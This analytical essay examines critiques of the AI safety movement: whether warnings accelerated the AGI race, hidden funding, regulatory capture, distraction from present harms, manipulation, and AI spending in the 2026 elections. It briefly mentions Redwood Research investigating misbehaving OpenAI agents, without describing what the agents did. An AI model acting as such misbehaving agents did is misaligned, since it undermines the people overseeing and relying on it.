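In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why they expected a campaign to raise awareness of AGI to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both already knew the argument and agreed it was entirely plausible that the campaign would make things worse. As he tells it, neither argued that the benefits would be greater or seemed very interested in the question. He published this account more than a decade later, in an essay where he claimed to have been right. But Legg's 2011 remark about a secret arms race shows that the idea was already circulating.

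Landau-Taylor admits that he had the wrong race in mind. He had pictured safety researchers rushing to build AGI before a credible foreign project could, but American companies competing for profit started racing first.

The computer engineer Wei Dai makes a related charge in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. For years MIRI hoped to build a friendly, world-changing AI itself, and Dai says this predictably drew DeepMind and OpenAI into the race. He objected to the plan as early as 2004, but he recommended then that MIRI do more towards "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI", the same activity that Landau-Taylor blames for the race.

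Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points this out in a reply to Dai. He doubts that MIRI's plan had much effect, because Demis Hassabis probably expected MIRI to fail and was not trying to beat it. He thinks there is a strong initial case that the publicity brought AGI closer, but also that it helped create the field of alignment. He still leans towards publicity, on the principle that people should generally hear about risks to their lives.

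Others saw the danger of OpenAI itself as soon as it was announced. In an essay that the Future of Life Institute republished as *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's plan to preventing a monopoly on nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for making them. Alexander showed foresight about openness, which OpenAI later largely abandoned, but his essay does not show that anyone in 2010 should have expected Yudkowsky's warnings to produce OpenAI.

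The advocates therefore knew that publicity might backfire, but it is much less clear that they should have kept quiet. If they had written only for AI researchers, who mostly weren't listening at the time, there might now be almost no AI safety field. Some of what they did is harder to defend. MIRI could have published all its warnings without also finding an investor for a company that meant to build AGI. Dai looked online for Yudkowsky's reasons for making that introduction but could not find them.

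### Would a convinced government race?

Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake to happen again with governments. He predicts that if campaigners persuade Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government will respond by paying for military research and taking over the work, probably employing the same researchers, rather than by regulating AI to a halt. He says it has responded this way to every powerful new technology of the past hundred years.

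The United States sometimes holds back from a technology, but it has been much more reluctant to do so when a military rival might go ahead. Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, but only after the government had spent about a quarter of a century developing them. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that use genetically edited embryos, and the government had no embryo-editing programme before that.

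Events in autumn 2026 partly tested Landau-Taylor's expectations. In September Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, so the risk arguments had hardly persuaded him. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported in October. His choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a matter of national security. That fits Landau-Taylor's expectations, but a task force falls far short of a military takeover of AI research.

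Trump's later remarks on AI regulation were mixed. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, "Trump says AI risks can be managed"). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The talks with China fit the prediction least well. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Treasury Secretary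 Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

A government that cared only about winning would have had less reason to set up a channel for incidents. But none of these promises would make either country train a model more slowly. American leaders also wanted to stay ahead of China long before most of them took superintelligence seriously, so the fact that they want to win is weak evidence that the AI risk argument made them want to.

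The closest match to the prediction came in early December, when The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies' models had found weaknesses, which the companies had reported to the government. The agency wanted any further work to go through a small team coordinating with it, so it was asking for both restraint and more control over the research. The companies said on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

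## Charges of hidden funding, distraction and manipulation

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump on AI, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Landau-Taylor had accused sincere people of making a mistake, but Sacks and many other critics think the AI safety movement is acting in bad faith.

Critics tend to combine four separate charges. The funding charge is that a few donors pay for what looks like independent concern. The capture charge is that the warnings help AI companies get rules that their rivals cannot meet. The distraction charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. The manipulation charge is that the methods of persuasion are wrong, whether or not the message is true. Evidence for one charge often doesn't support another, and some of the charges are hard to reconcile.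 For example, the funding and capture charges fit poorly when a donor pays campaigners to seek a ban on superintelligence, because that doesn't obviously help an AI company.

### What $2.879 billion can and cannot show

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. She had found hundreds of them, and Fortune (2025) reports that she traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a larger map, with a total of $2.879 billion.

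She is right that the donors are few. Moskovitz's money helped pay for MIRI, CSET, the Horizon fellows and part of RAND's work on AI, so an official who heard the same warning from all four might have thought it had broader support than it did.

The total is a much weaker guide to spending on campaigning. Weiss-Blatt's 2025 figure covered efforts to "study or mitigate" the risk, so it includes a doctoral student's experiments as well as a lobbyist's salary. *AI safety money floods into political races*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026), found that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October. That is less than 2 per cent of the $2.879 billion total, though the two figures cover different periods.

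A map of grants also cannot show whether the money or the belief came first. Yudkowsky was warning about AI more than a decade before Open Philanthropy made it a priority, and Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak about its risks. The order is harder to tell for a 25-year-old whose first employer is a think tank that Moskovitz funds. She may already have been worried when she applied, or she may have picked up the worry from her colleagues.

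The map also does not show that the money produced the public's distrust. Much of the anger in 2026 was about data centres and jobs. On 3 November voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and messages about extinction had come last in the Seismic Foundation's test the year before. Even if the donors were trying to manufacture fear of superintelligence, most of the public's feeling was about other things.

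In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the Foundation for Freedom Online, a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, makes a version of the charge that doesn't depend on totals. The foundation describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear strengthens demands to give the evaluators more power. Each of these links exists, but much the same links would exist if the results were alarming because the AI models were dangerous. The foundation also objects that the head of METR, which tests AI models, favours open borders, but this has no bearing on whether the tests are sound.

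The more worrying links are financial. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. Curi notes that Coefficient Giving also has close ties to Anthropic executives. A safety group that wanted to call for Anthropic to close might be seeking grants from people with a financial stake in the company or friends there. This gives the group a reason to understate the danger, the reverse of what Sacks alleges.

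### The industry's own campaign

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a wave of attacks on AI safety groups. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, which publishes investigations of the AI industry under the name Model Republic. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

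Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with a stake in the outcome, including the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Leading the Future, a political group that the firm's founders helped fund. Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign applies equally to the accusers and their targets.

Johnston's data support only a weaker claim. He looked for accounts pushing the backlash, so he cannot say what share of all critics have ties to the industry. Coxon's posts had also drawn about 173 million views by then, so one would expect a sharp rise in the backlash even without coordination. Johnston also found critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who think the fear of AI is industry hype, and he grants that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the warnings.

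One of the groups in his analysis, Innovation Council Action, campaigns against AI regulation. In *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, Hashim (2026) found a Utah company filing that lists three directors. Two are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded, and the third appears to be a consultant who manages Vice-President Vance's relations with donors. Craft Ventures said it was not a donor and that employees may join boards in a personal capacity. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 elections, but its political committee closed without raising or spending anything.

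Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* has better evidence of concealment. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, noticed that many influencers' shortened links passed through the same web address before reaching an article. That address recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many of the links ended on pages whose addresses named Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm, as the source of the visit. Old code from the firm's site describes paying people for clicks and sign-ups. Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, promoted by more than 80 influencers. Most of the articles attacked AI companies as "woke", defended chip sales to China or opposed regulation, but three urged caution about AI.

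Most of the posts did not indicate that anyone had paid for them. One did, and it named Build American AI, the sister organisation of Leading the Future. The links make payment likely, but they do not prove that any particular post was paid for or who paid. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Marketing agencies working for Build American AI offered creators $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to the newsletter Obsolete. In another case, a supposed reporter called Michael Chen emailed a lawyer at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, to ask for comment. Johnston found in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was a bot. It wrote for an AI-generated site that attacked the industry's critics, and Leading the Future appeared to be paying for the site.

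The investigators have interests too. The Midas Project is an advocacy group that wants tighter control of AI companies. Hashim edits Transformer, whose publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received grants from Coefficient Giving. The Foundation for Freedom Online complains about this kind of subsidised journalism. Weiss-Blatt is a committed critic of the people she maps. Since none of them is neutral, findings that an opponent could check, such as the Utah filing, the web links and published grants, deserve the most weight.

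### Who paid for the 2026 elections

Some of this money is visible in American elections because super PACs must report their donors. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC concerned with AI, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it another $25 million. Public First, which has strong backing from Anthropic, wants tighter rules. Guardrails Alliance, whose supporters include technology workers and teachers' unions, tries to make the AI industry's money a liability for any candidate who takes it.

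The published totals differ because the people counting included different things. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, used Transformer's tracker of official filings, while Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, used a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) covers what donors gave rather than what committees spent.

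| What the count covers | Source | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by pro-industry super PACs | Gage | $27.9 million |
| Spending by safety and anti-industry super PACs | Gage | $44.4 million |
| Spending by safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October | Curi | $48 million |
| Spending by AI super PACs on all sides | Stan | $79 million |
| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic | Campaign Legal Center | over $180 million |

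The safety side spent more for and against candidates, even though Leading the Future started with about $100 million in August 2025. By mid-October 2026, Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Together, those figures account for only about half of the original sum. Some of the rest may have been pledges, and some may have gone to groups and activities that the filings don't cover. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected.

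Whether the safety side is independent of the industry depends on how one classifies Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic's gifts as industry money, while Gage's figures put the super PACs it supports on the safety side. Both labels are accurate, since Anthropic is a very large AI company whose founders worry about AI. It has given $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the use of its money for elections. This condition has limited effect, because a group that receives money for other purposes can spend more of its remaining money on elections.

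Advertisements funded by AI super PACs often gave voters no way to tell that AI was the issue. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "MAGA", Trump's movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

The money probably didn't buy much. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it had entered. The Democrats Public First supported won and most of its Republicans lost, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so its candidates might have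 had the same results without its support.

### What a company seeking capture would do

Some critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means getting a regulator to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, argues that AI companies use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Sacks says much the same about the companies' proposals to slow down together.

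Safety rules can favour large companies over small ones. If a law required safety tests that cost $30 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while a company with $60 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the law even if the tests were useless.

A company trying to do this would support rules that cost every developer about the same. The main American proposals have not worked that way. No model known at the time met the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Such thresholds exempt small companies at first. But as computing gets cheaper, a threshold set in computing operations will cover smaller companies unless it is raised, so a company worried about future competitors might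 be content to wait.

OpenAI's record partly fits the charge. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. The next month Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. OpenAI then opposed the California bill, as Google and Meta did, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's president became one of the largest donors to a group that fights regulation. The company seems to want as few binding rules as possible, and the warnings about extinction did not help it achieve that.

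Altman may also have found the warnings useful for attracting money and researchers. In 2015, when he was looking for both, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By November 2023 he was saying he did not think we would all go extinct. He may have dropped a pitch he no longer needed, or the chatbots' good behaviour may have reassured him.

Leaders of some of the companies that gain most from AI have played down its dangers, which would be surprising if talk of extinction were good for business. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos called it overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the way AI works to a microwave oven. Their companies were far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic at the time.

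The charge fits Anthropic best, because it asks for stricter rules, pays a group that campaigns for them, and would probably find them easier to meet than most of its rivals would. It criticised the first draft of the California bill, got changes, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company whose leaders sincerely feared AI would have done all this too. Support for rules that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity. Its six-week delay in training a new model did put it at a disadvantage, but a small one that it chose for itself. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would be harder to judge, since it could both make everyone safer and protect those companies' lead.

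### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions, makes a different accusation, that talk of extinction helps companies avoid rules. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the American tobacco companies, which responded to the evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research. In Kayser-Bril's view, AI executives instead point to a bigger danger in the future. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, with problems such as discrimination and deepfakes in mind. Official lists of AI risks from 2016 and 2021 had not mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction, then praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United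 States. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks the executives probably just noticed that the story worked.

The dates fit, but ChatGPT came out between the official lists and the speech. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper that criticises the distraction argument premise by premise, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT made people more interested in AI and more worried about where it was going. Kayser-Bril also treats the March 2023 call for a pause as a trick by executives, although the heads of the three leading laboratories had not signed it. The AI Act that Europe adopted in 2024 kept rules against discrimination and added duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

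AlgorithmWatch's fuller case is philosophical. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks matter but object to multiplying small probabilities by enormous numbers of future people. By that method, if the future could hold a trillion lives, a 1 per cent chance of extinction counts as ten billion expected deaths. That is more than everyone now alive, and it outweighs any case of a computer unfairly refusing someone a benefit. They reply that the 1 per cent is only an opinion, because nobody has observed many civilisations building AI and counted how many survived, and that rights are not quantities that a large enough number can outweigh.

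This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the trillion future people, but many people who worry about AI do not. The expected loss is enormous even if one counts only people alive today, though the doubt about the 1 per cent remains.

Müller and Spielkamp also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for a company, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control, and nobody will care about profits if it doesn't. That explains why a company might pay for research on extinction risk, but not why it would welcome the resulting policies. A pause or a ban on superintelligence would cost AI companies far more than a rule against biased hiring software.

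Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments run in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

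The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
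| AI can cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, they would expect three or four p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck alone, so they adjusted the values upwards. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to the one the distraction charge predicts. The exception, in the second experiment, narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group thought AI more likely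 to cause present harms than existential ones.

So reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least immediately after they read five headlines. Years of such coverage might have a different effect. A person can also worry more about every risk at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time to divide among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, therefore treats the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

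The evidence that AI risk has distracted institutions from present harms is mostly anecdotal. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, and a fellow it placed with Martin Heinrich, one of the senators who led the Senate's work on AI. The money was diverted only if the donors would otherwise have spent it on present harms, and people who chose the cause by counting possible deaths probably would not have. Legislators' time is a more plausible example of diversion. Hashim and Irwin report that in the same week of October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to children. Concern about superintelligence evidently had not prevented action on harm to children, though different officials were doing the work.

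### Four cases of possible manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle sorts the main accounts into three groups. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason, as subliminal advertising is supposed to do. Others define it as trickery that leads the target into a mistake, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. Still others define it as pressure that falls short of force, such as nagging or making someone feel guilty.

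If a creator accepts money to make a video about AI and does not mention the payment, viewers can still follow the argument and reject it, so the video neither bypasses their reason nor pressures them. But they will probably think that the creator chose the subject because it seemed important, and this false belief makes the warning more persuasive. That is trickery even if every sentence in the video is true. The same applies to the posts that Dowdell traced. Labeling the content as paid would correct the false belief, but it would not fix a misleading title, and ControlAI has helped make videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

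The philosopher Moti Gorin has argued that a speaker can manipulate people even by giving them good reasons, if the speaker does not care whether the reasons are good. His argument would apply to a creator who would have made the opposite video for the same fee.

The charge of manipulation does not apply to Tallinn, who lent his name to Yudkowsky's argument after checking it and believing it. He has also explained publicly that he was using his reputation to get the argument heard, and the method still worked. It was reasonable for listeners to treat his opinion as evidence, as long as they remembered that he was an expert on software and not on superintelligence. They also needed to know that he later held shares in DeepMind and Anthropic, because an investor who calls a technology dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful, and listeners are entitled to take that into account.

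The novels for olympiad winners are harder to judge. A Harry Potter story made up largely of lessons in reasoning does not bypass anyone's reason, and a prizewinner could leave it unread. But the winners were teenagers, and the funders hoped that some of them would change their life plans. A teenager who took the book for an ordinary prize was missing relevant information. Two lines inside the cover, saying who had paid and why, would have supplied it. The organisers might then have refused the books, since they did not want to hand out recruiting material. If so, the scheme worked partly because its purpose was not stated, which counts against it under Ruthenis's test of whether a plan would survive everyone knowing about it. Disclosure would also help a 16-year-old less than an adult, who has more experience of gifts given for a purpose.

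A safety group might offer a researcher a higher salary to leave a team that makes AI more powerful. The offer adds an option without removing any, so it is not pressure unless the group adds something like a 24-hour deadline. The group can want the researcher to leave the other team as well as join its own without deceiving anyone, but hiding that aim could be deceptive. A researcher who knew that the main purpose was to take them away from their old work might ask how much anyone cared about the new work and whether the job would last. Disclosing the aim would resolve the concern about deception, but the researcher could still gradually come to believe whatever their new salary depended on, as also happens to people at AI companies.

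Disclosure works less well than one might hope, even when the fault is plain concealment. In an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Viewers who see "sponsored by ControlAI" or "paid for by Build American AI" at the start of a video know to be careful, but they probably don't know how much to discount what follows.
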